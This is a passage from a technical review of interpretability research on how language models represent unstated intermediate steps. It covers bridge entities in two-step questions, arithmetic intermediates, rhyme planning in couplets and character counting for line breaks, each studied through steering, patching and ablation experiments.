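A swap outside the J-space could still work indirectly if it caused later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers held the bridge entity's J-space coordinates at their original values while they swapped the remainder. The success rate fell from 28% to 6% (last row), so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

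The large remainder may contain information about the prompts that the model doesn't need for the answer. The prompts that imply China share more than the idea of China, and a probe built from averages picks that up too. A probe can therefore find a direction that is strongly present but has little effect on the answer, which is a reason to test probes with interventions.

This result is mixed evidence on the endpoint view. It shows that the model uses a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. But vocabulary tokens can name the part that has most of the effect, so defenders of the view don't have to accept that an important middle step lacks a name on these questions. The result is weaker evidence about questions whose middle step would be hard to put into words.

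### Intermediate values in arithmetic

Arithmetic gives a clearer order of steps than facts do. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The correct answer is 49, and the natural route is

4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49

Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. The J-lens showed none of the values 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together before separating. The value 21 reached the top around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

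A ranking can't show that the model uses these values, so the researchers also changed them using a method that doesn't involve the J-lens. To change 21 to another value, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the first sum had the new value, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the answer as expected at around layer 71 but had no effect at much earlier or later layers. The same method worked for 42 at around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

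These are the layers where the J-lens had shown each value reaching the top. The timing makes sense if the model computes the values one after another. A patch made too early is probably overwritten when the model computes the true value, and one made too late changes a number the model has already used. The reviewer points out that the researchers examined only some of the layers, so the boundaries between the steps may be less sharp than they look.

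This also fits *Hopping Too Late*'s explanation of why longer chains fail. If the first result isn't ready until 71% of the way through the model, the remaining steps have to fit into the last 29%.

In a related experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers separately swapped the value 63 into two steps of a calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The model's answer depends on which step 63 goes into, so the direction for 63 evidently doesn't carry a fixed answer.

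The same experiment also found the word "doubled", which isn't in the prompt either. The model seems to combine "multiply" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. So a nameable intermediate can be an operation as well as a thing or a number. The researchers suggest that the model may partly combine "+ 7" in the same way, but that the result can't be identified with the J-lens because English has no single word for adding seven.

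The J-lens also missed the first addition. The value 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the J-lens vectors for "4" or "17" for those of other numbers had essentially no effect on the answer. The model has to use both numbers to get 21, so it must represent them in some way that these vectors don't capture. In an attribution graph built from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the answer came from unlabeled parts of the activations.

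### Two-step questions compared with ordinary text

A swap tests one concept at a time, while removing the most active J-lens vectors tests many at once. This removal ruined Sonnet 4.5's answers to two-step questions but left most of its predictions on ordinary text intact. To see what else depends on these vectors, the researchers repeated the removal on fourteen tasks and varied the range of layers.

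Even the widest range had little effect on multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a review is positive, or finding an answer in a given passage. It had a large effect on two-step questions, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. On these tasks Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5.

On school maths problems, the model did much better after the removal when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Once the model has written "42", it can read it back as an input token and doesn't have to keep it in the J-space.

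When removing the J-space did change a prediction on ordinary text, the prediction often depended on something the model had inferred. One prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, which the passage didn't state. Without the J-space, the model's continuations were still fluent but more generic.

Removal is an imprecise method, however. It also sharply reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, many of which ask for a single fact and need no middle step. TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer, while multiple-choice questions let it pick one from a list. Removal may therefore have partly damaged the model's general ability to produce answers, even though the researchers spared its most likely next words. The near-total failure on two-step questions fits the view that the model needs the bridge entity, but the swaps are better evidence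 because they let researchers predict what the model will say instead.

### Does the bridge already contain the answer?

A swap could change the answer without the model doing a second step of recall. Spiders are closely associated with the number eight, so the J-lens vector for "spider" might partly point towards "8", and the vector for "ant" towards "6". Swapping the vectors would then also swap the answers directly.

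The researchers tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by swapping either the bridge entities ("spider" and "ant") or the answers ("8" and "6") at different layers. If the bridge swap works only because it includes a bit of the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

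The comparison covers only questions where the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how the model answered the others. The answer swaps might also start working only in later layers because the J-lens vector for "8" is a poor match for how the model represents that number in earlier layers. Swapping it there would then do little even if the answer were already present. The arithmetic patches don't depend on J-lens vectors, and they still show the steps in order.

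### Are France and Paris related by simple addition?

A subtler possibility is that the model adds two separate inferences to get the answer. The reviewer gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might infer from "champagne" that the answer is related to France and from "capital city" that it is a capital, then add these to get "Paris" without having to identify the country and then look up its capital.

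Suppose the vectors have this structure:

v(France) = F + N and v(Paris) = F + K

v(China) = C + N and v(Beijing) = C + K

Here F and C stand for anything French or Chinese, N for being a country and K for being a capital. Swapping France for China moves the activation in the direction

v(China) − v(France) = C − F

and swapping Paris for Beijing moves it in exactly the same direction. This is the same difficulty as with "big" and its Chinese translation. On this account a bridge swap changes the answer, but it tells us nothing about the order of the steps.

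The neuron results fit this account as well as they fit a two-step one. If Llama adds "something Texan" to "a capital", suppressing the Texan part should give the capital of another state, and suppressing the capital part should give "Texas". Arora and colleagues found both. The graph from Lindsey and colleagues, in which "Texas" and "say a capital" jointly lead to "Austin", doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either.

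If France and Paris were both just expressions of something French, swapping either should work about equally well at any layer. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge worked better than swapping the answer in the layers where the model had probably identified the country but not yet the capital. Because of this timing difference, the reviewer thinks the addition account is unlikely for Anthropic's results.

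Simple addition is also a poor fit for questions where different bridges share an answer. Spiders and octopuses both have eight limbs that people might call legs. If adding "leg count" to either "spider" or "octopus" gave "8", then "spider" and "octopus" would have to be the same vector. Real vectors only have to satisfy such equations approximately, but the argument gets stronger as more animals share a number. Countries and capitals don't have this problem because they come in pairs.

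The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B is less favourable to the two-step account. The reviewer's team wrote new questions that Qwen could answer and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Bridge swaps had some effect, but answer swaps worked better throughout. On some prompts, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective, as the addition account predicts.

The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related by addition. That is plausible, but it means the objection may be right for those questions. A better test would use questions where many bridges share an answer, and would compare the two swaps layer by layer, as Anthropic did. Until someone does this, the evidence that models look up a bridge before the answer is good for recent Claude models and unclear for Qwen.

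Under the addition account, the middle step would be different but still present, because the model would represent something Texan while answering a question that never mentions Texas. But this step would be easier to reconcile with the endpoint view. Arora and colleagues list a neuron that responds to various places in Texas, and "Dallas" is an ordinary input for such a neuron. If the neuron simply added something Texan to the output, one description of its input and one of its output would cover most of its role. In a true two-step lookup, later layers use "Texas" to retrieve a further fact, which neither description includes.

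### Could the model use a shortcut?

The model may also have learned some answers directly. Texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too, and a model could link the two without representing Texas. If it relied entirely on this shortcut, changing its representation of Texas would not affect the answer. The successful swaps therefore rule out the possibility that the model used only the shortcut for those questions.

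The swap results don't rule out a model that has both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas. A strong enough swap could make the route through Texas override the direct link. Some swaps may have failed because the direct link was stronger on those questions. The failures could equally come from J-lens vectors that match the bridge concept badly, and the success rates alone can't separate these explanations. One could test whether failures are more common for pairs of words that often appear together in training data.

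Shortcuts are less of a worry for arithmetic. Few texts are likely to contain the exact expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and replacing the intermediate value 21 or 42 changed the answer to what the remaining operations give for the new value. For facts, it is hard to know what a production model's training data contained, which is one reason some researchers train small models on invented facts.

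## Steering the planned rhyme: features for words not yet due

A model can use a bridge entity such as "Texas" without ever writing it. It also seems to represent some words several tokens before it writes them. Rhyming poetry is a convenient place to look for such words, because the end of one line limits the choice of last word in the next.

When a model completes a couplet with a correct rhyme, it may have written most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and found a rhyming word only at the end, which researchers call *improvisation*. Or it may have represented a rhyming word from the start and chosen the other words to lead up to it. The finished line could be the same either way, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell which happened.

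### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation at an early position that affects which word it writes later. In *backward planning*, this representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word. "Planning" here describes cause and effect inside the network and does not imply intention. Training on next-token prediction can produce it because the activations at one position also help the model predict later tokens.

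*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses almost the same two conditions and gives an example that meets only one. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write the next word, "is", whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably has no influence on that word.

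Both definitions require an intervention, so being able to predict a later word from the model's activations doesn't satisfy them. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, one could probably predict many later numbers from its activations, even though the task needs no planning.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In the best-known case, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can each contribute to several later layers, and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

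Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is evidence that the model plans both the last word and the words leading up to it, because both changed. The model wrote "powerful", which suits a habit, instead of "starving", which suits a rabbit. Injecting a feature for "green" made the model end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

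Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Lindsey and colleagues injected words in 25 poems, and the injected word appeared in the line 70% of the time. The intervention worked only at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

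Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To decide whether the model had planned "habit", they looked for a feature that met two criteria:

- **It encodes the later word.** The word is among the top tokens when the logit lens reads the feature's writing vector.
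- **It influences the words before it.** Suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text.

No feature or group of features met both criteria before "habit". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. They seemed to combine with features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, which were active on phrases like "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised.

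The criteria are strict, but the same model met them on some programming tasks. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second items, which Python programmers select with the index 1. A feature for this "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1". The method can therefore detect planning in Gemma-2-2B, which makes its failure to find any in the couplet more informative. It could still have missed a plan represented as a sound, because the first criterion requires a feature that promotes a particular word.

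### Where does the model keep the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude write 105 first lines for each group. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

from 85 lines per group, and tested it on the other 20. They added the vector to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

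Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. But steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The choice of position matters because the last word is part of the input. Making the model's representation of "brick" resemble that of a word ending in "-ain" may do much the same as changing the prompt. A model that improvises its rhyme at the end of the next line would also match the new sound. Steering at the last word therefore shows where the model gets the rhyme from, but it isn't good evidence of planning by itself.

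The line break is more informative because it isn't a rhyming word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at different positions. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing, with Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

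On ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies alone. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, so the models don't carry this much information about later words in all text. Still, a probe could predict the rhyming word just by detecting the sound of the first line and guessing a common word that rhymes with it.

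To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched the activation at the line break, replacing it with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts. Patching the last word worked well in early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect.

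They traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. But Maar and colleagues found that the same model could still rhyme and plan well when they blocked attention to the line break and left the last word available, so it evidently has more than one way to get the rhyme.

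These results show that Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there, but not that the model has chosen a word by then. It could be storing the sound of the first line's last word to use at the end of the second line.

Jacopin looked for planning in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt had a third line ending in "about" and a fourth that stopped after "And found a hidden passage", leaving only the last word to write. Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn while suppressing the features for words like "about". In Gemma, the probability of "around" was 0.457 when the intervention was at the last position and about 0.00000005 when it was at any other.

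An earlier version of the paper treated this as a replication of the result on Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a July 2026 correction, the intervention in these models worked at the final token of the prompt and did nothing at the line break. The final token comes immediately before the rhyming word, so the experiment shows only that a feature for "around" makes the model write "around" next, which an ordinary output description covers.

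Jacopin uses *prolepsis* for the broader pattern in which the model commits to an answer in early layers, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to layers, so a model could show prolepsis without preparing for any word beyond the next one.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

In one example from Maar and colleagues, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight" words, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The intermediate words changed too, but this isn't enough to show backward planning, because steering could alter them without making the new rhyme any more natural.

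To test this, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model could choose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance only if the rest of the second line led up to it. All 23 models passed, and in most of them lines written under steering did about as well as other lines.

This is the best evidence of backward planning in open models. The poem's topic can't easily explain the result, since steering leaves the text of the first line unchanged. But the test doesn't show how early the preparation begins. A model could write most of the line without preparing for the rhyme and then add "bathed in a golden", which sets up "light" only a few words in advance.

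Maar and colleagues' findings in Gemma 2 9B fit this shorter kind of planning. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the model's predictions mainly near its end. Patching just these heads recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets the researchers analysed.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the models met the condition for forward planning, as a steering experiment showed. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified features for a different one. In the larger models, the new rhyme appeared up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

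They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered versions of the second line, and had the models complete each version while still steering them towards the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme, the models should have been better at completing it with the rhyme than at completing the original. The models did about equally well with both, although the larger ones did slightly better with the steered line.

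The circuit they found helps explain this. The rhyme has little effect on how the model starts the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyming sound.

The two studies reach different conclusions about Qwen3 models partly because they use different tests. Suppose a steered line raises the chance of an "-ight" word from 5% to 15% when the model has no other information about the rhyme. Maar and colleagues would detect this because they remove the first line. But if steering raises the chance to 40% with either version of the line, Hanna and Ameisen would see no difference. Qwen3 may therefore do some backward planning that is too weak for their test to detect. Running both tests on the same lines would help settle this.

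### Planning a few words ahead

There is better evidence for planning over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that follows. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an". On prompts where models had wrongly chosen "a", amplifying the features fivefold greatly improved their performance. The features had little effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

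They also found a few features in the larger models that promote one rhyming word shortly before it is due, such as one for "night" before "in the night". Amplifying these features in children's stories sometimes made the models write the whole phrase, not just the word. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues tested whether a planned answer affects the words before it, or whether those words determine the answer. In one example, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 but 4 were lost. The model normally answers "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of samples for this question and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so on this question the steering must have affected the number directly as well as the verb.

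*Verbalizable Representations* gives an example of planning in a Claude model. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, swapping representations could change whether a poem ended with "the coming fight" or "the morning light". A change of rhyme sound couldn't explain this, because "fight" and "light" rhyme. The preceding word also changed to suit the new ending, so the example is also evidence of backward planning, at least over one word.

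The reviewer's team couldn't reproduce the poetry results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which may be partly because of where the model stores the rhyme. Anthropic's test applied the J-lens at the line break, and Ma and Rui found that Qwen3 models don't use the rhyme information stored there. The J-lens identifies directions that affect later output, so it would tend to miss information the model doesn't use. Trying the same swaps at the last word of the first line could test this explanation.

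Qwen's line breaks seem to contain other information about poems. After one line that could have been prose or verse, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". When the reviewer's team steered against these tokens in another poem, the model stopped rhyming. The result is preliminary, because they tested only two hand-picked poems and steering can damage a model in other ways. If it holds up, these features may help the model recognise that a rhyme is required, without representing which word to use.

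### Why the studies disagree about which models plan

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Conclusion about couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Forward and backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Positions before each new word | Improvisation on the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or line break | Forward and backward planning in all models |
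| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Last word and line break | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme from the line break |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | Only the final token matters |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues call planning universal, counting models in which steering works only at the last word. Ma and Rui describe those models as conditioning on the rhyming word, and reserve "planning site" for positions where patching changes the rhyme. The two studies' measurements at the line break are compatible. Both found a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, the other family in which Maar and colleagues found one.

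The choice between steering and patching seems to matter less. When Ma and Rui replaced patching with steering vectors, they got the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Patching has the advantage that the new activation comes from a real run of the model. Steering can push a feature well beyond its normal range, so it may show what a model can do with a representation rather than what it usually does.

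Steering results also depend on where the vector is added and how success is measured. Jacopin tried to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with six methods that didn't use a cross-layer transcoder, including vectors based on average differences, and none produced the target. Maar and colleagues succeeded with similar vectors in every model they tested, but they usually added them at the last word of the first line and counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. Jacopin added them just before the output and checked whether the target became the model's top prediction. A vector for a rhyme sound may have little effect that late.

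Larger models generally do better on these tests, but size can't be the only factor. Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme from the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, doesn't. Differences in architecture or training probably matter too.

The evidence is also weaker for individual words than for rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues tried to make two Gemma models end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 points in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, although two models from different generations can't establish a trend.

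Open models clearly carry information about the rhyme forward, and many seem to prepare for the rhyming word at least shortly before writing it. The evidence that a model represents a particular rhyming word as early as the start of the line still comes mainly from Claude.

### A planned word is still an output token

A defender of the endpoint view can accept all of this. A feature for "rabbit" makes the model more likely to write "rabbit", and the model does write it, so the output description is correct even though the word comes several tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen's findings give this objection some support. Planning features seem simply to represent the planned word and aren't specific to planning, so a survey would probably label them correctly.

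The model later writes the words it plans, so they are weaker counterexamples than bridge entities such as "spider". If every later token counts as output, as it does for the J-lens, a planned word is an ordinary output.

But the label "makes 'rabbit' more likely" leaves out how the feature affects the words before "rabbit". In the task with articles, Hanna and Ameisen again amplified features for words such as "accountant", but kept the model's other features fixed so that only the direct effect on the output remained. The effect was much smaller, and it worsened the choice of article as often as it improved it. Most of the useful influence on "an" must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote "an" itself.

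Someone who looks only at the direct effect of the "accountant" feature would miss this influence. They could guess from English grammar that "accountant" should lead to "an", but not whether a particular model uses the feature this way. For example, the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a".

The objection shows that tokens can describe the features for planned words. It gives weaker support to the claim that token descriptions are enough to explain what a feature does, because backward planning depends on how the rest of the model uses the planned word.

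### Features for a rhyme sound

Some features used in rhyming don't correspond to a particular word. Maar and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, it also tends to be active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second, where the rhyme is already complete. The pattern was systematic across 100 couplets.

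The feature also affects the output. The researchers took a line ending in "weep" and steered the model away from a feature for "-eep" words and towards the one for "-ight" words. The new rhyme appeared in 832 of 1,000 completions. Because the intervention specified only the sound, the endings varied and included "night", "bright", "light" and "might".

No single token names this feature well. Even if a vocabulary contains the fragment "ight", some words that rhyme with "night", such as "white", aren't spelled with it, and "weight" is spelled with it but doesn't rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models can use several features for one rhyme, representing the end of a word like "stayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The tokens that most activate these features are often word fragments that spell the same sound differently.

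The "-ight" feature is still easy to describe in ordinary language. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and makes other such words more likely. Like the features for smallness that several languages share, it is hard to describe with a list of tokens but fits the broader endpoint view. The input description needs a small addition for the line break, where the feature responds to the previous line and the need for another rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, which is consistent with the finding that steering there doesn't work in Llama.

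The size of the feature dictionary may also affect whether researchers find features for sounds or for individual words. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin found that the relevant features in a dictionary of about 426,000 fell into 35 rhyme groups. A dictionary of about 2.5 million features for the same model had separate features for individual words. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 million features, which may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit", while studies of smaller models more often found features for sounds.

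## Quantities and operations that no single token names

A list of rhyming words gives a fair idea of a feature for a rhyme sound. Lists are much less helpful for the hardest cases, which are quantities such as "42 characters since the last line break" and operations such as "give the opposite of this word". Researchers have studied one of these cases, how a model decides when to start a new line, in unusual detail.

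### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word wouldn't fit. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which come without character counts. The text doesn't state the maximum width either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

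Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters including a space and a full stop. The model therefore needs something like this calculation:

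50 − 42 = 8 characters left, and 10 > 8, so start a new line

The model gave the line break a probability of 79%. An attribution graph for this prompt contained features for the width of the previous line, the position in the current line, the distance from the limit and the planned next word. None of these quantities appears in the prompt or the output.

### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues found that ten features in the first few layers depend on the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either feature alone.

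Each feature has a short, accurate input description, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line". Like the features for rhyme sounds, these features fit the endpoint view, but a list of tokens couldn't describe them because almost any token can occur at those positions.

Reading the activating texts wasn't enough to find these descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they couldn't tell how the features differed until they tested them on text with known line widths. An automatic labeller given only the top examples might well have assigned many of these features the same label.

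Count features are harder to describe by their effect on the output. At 42 characters, the model should write a line break if the limit is 50 and the next word is long, but an ordinary word if the limit is 100. The feature's effect on any token therefore depends on other quantities. Entropy neurons also affect the output without promoting particular tokens, but they adjust the final prediction, while count features supply a number for later steps to use. The circuit does end in features with a simple effect on the output, called "break predictors", which make a line break more likely when the next word wouldn't fit.

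### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in its three main dimensions. The averages would lie on a straight line if the model represented the count by the strength of a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the averages. The ten features mark points along the curve, and combinations of neighbouring features approximate the stretches in between.

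If the model represented counts along a straight line, nearby counts would be hard to tell apart. With equal spacing, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's normalization steps, which rescale vectors to a similar length, would remove much of this difference. The model could instead give each count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable without very long vectors or that many dimensions.

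A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare two vectors by transforming them linearly and taking a dot product. If the count c and the width k were each represented as a strength along one direction, the result would be proportional to c × k. That gives 42 × 50 = 2,100 when 8 characters are left, but 60 × 100 = 6,000 when 40 are left, so a high score wouldn't mean the line is nearly full.

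Now suppose that the model places both numbers on a circle, with 2° for each character:

count c = (cos 2c°, sin 2c°)

width k = (cos 2k°, sin 2k°)

The dot product is cos(2(k − c)°), which depends only on how many characters are left. If the head first rotates the count by 16°, the score becomes cos(2(k − c − 8)°). This is highest when 8 characters are left, whatever the width.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do much the same thing. These *boundary heads* compare the character count at the current token with the line width, which the model represents at the previous line break. They transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The first head they examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, so one head isn't enough. The model adds the outputs of about three heads with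 different offsets, and the sum separates the values.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers built such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that when a random position before a line break was paired with a random position before an ordinary token, it ranked the first higher 91% of the time. They attribute the errors partly to the boundary's simplicity and partly to the model's imperfect guesses about the next word.

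Many attention heads together produce the count. Each important head in the first layer roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The output of each first-layer head is close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds these outputs, so someone examining the heads one at a time could easily miss it.

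### Changing the count inside the model

To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the dimensions that contain it from one early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions.

They also changed the count in the prompt about aluminum. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c is the average at some other count c, the new activation is

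h_new = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Making this change in three early layers at the last token, with a matching change at the token before it, altered whether the model started a new line. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. A similar intervention on the number of characters left also worked.

Another test changed the prompt instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of code changes, these heads also attend to the symbol "@@", after which the count may need to restart. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break.

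Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. The strings that disrupted this prediction most were mainly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||", and they also tended to divert the counting heads' attention most. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to find a mistake that the model would make.

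The detailed analysis covers only one behaviour in one proprietary model. Gurnee and colleagues also published attribution graphs for a line-break prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, so others can check whether open models use a similar method.

### When does a count appear as a word?

A model may track a count without representing it as a number word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with 11 passages of line-wrapped text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the passage, state a character count, or give the first letter of that count. The paper checked whether numbers appeared in the J-lens, then swapped the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties.

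They ran a similar experiment with eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The table shows one example from each experiment.

| Task | Relevant words in the J-lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the line-wrapped text | No numbers | None |
| State the character count | Numbers at 20 positions | "46" became "65" |
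| Give the first letter of the count | Numbers at more than 20 positions | "F" became "S" |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" | None |
| Say whether the passage switches language | "Spanish" | None |
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | "Spanish" | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |

The results were similar across the other passages. In the first-letter task, the model never writes a number, yet numbers appear in the J-lens more often than when it has to state the count. The model seems to put the count into words internally when it needs to use it in a further step.

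The failed swap in the first row adds little evidence by itself, because a swap does almost nothing when neither concept is present. More importantly, the model wrapped the text correctly without any readable number, so it must have had information about the line's length in some other form. A curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would explain this, but neither paper shows that Sonnet 4.5 has one.

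The language experiment gives stronger evidence on this point. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the swap had something to act on. The swap changed essentially every answer that required the model to name the language or use it to find another fact, but had almost no effect on continuing the passage or detecting an inserted French sentence. However, the researchers intervened only at the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the "Spanish" J-lens vector at those positions, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead.

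Anthropic's researchers describe tasks like wrapping lines as automatic and contrast them with tasks that require flexible reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which category a new task belongs to. If they classify a task afterwards by checking whether it needs the J-space, the distinction doesn't explain much.

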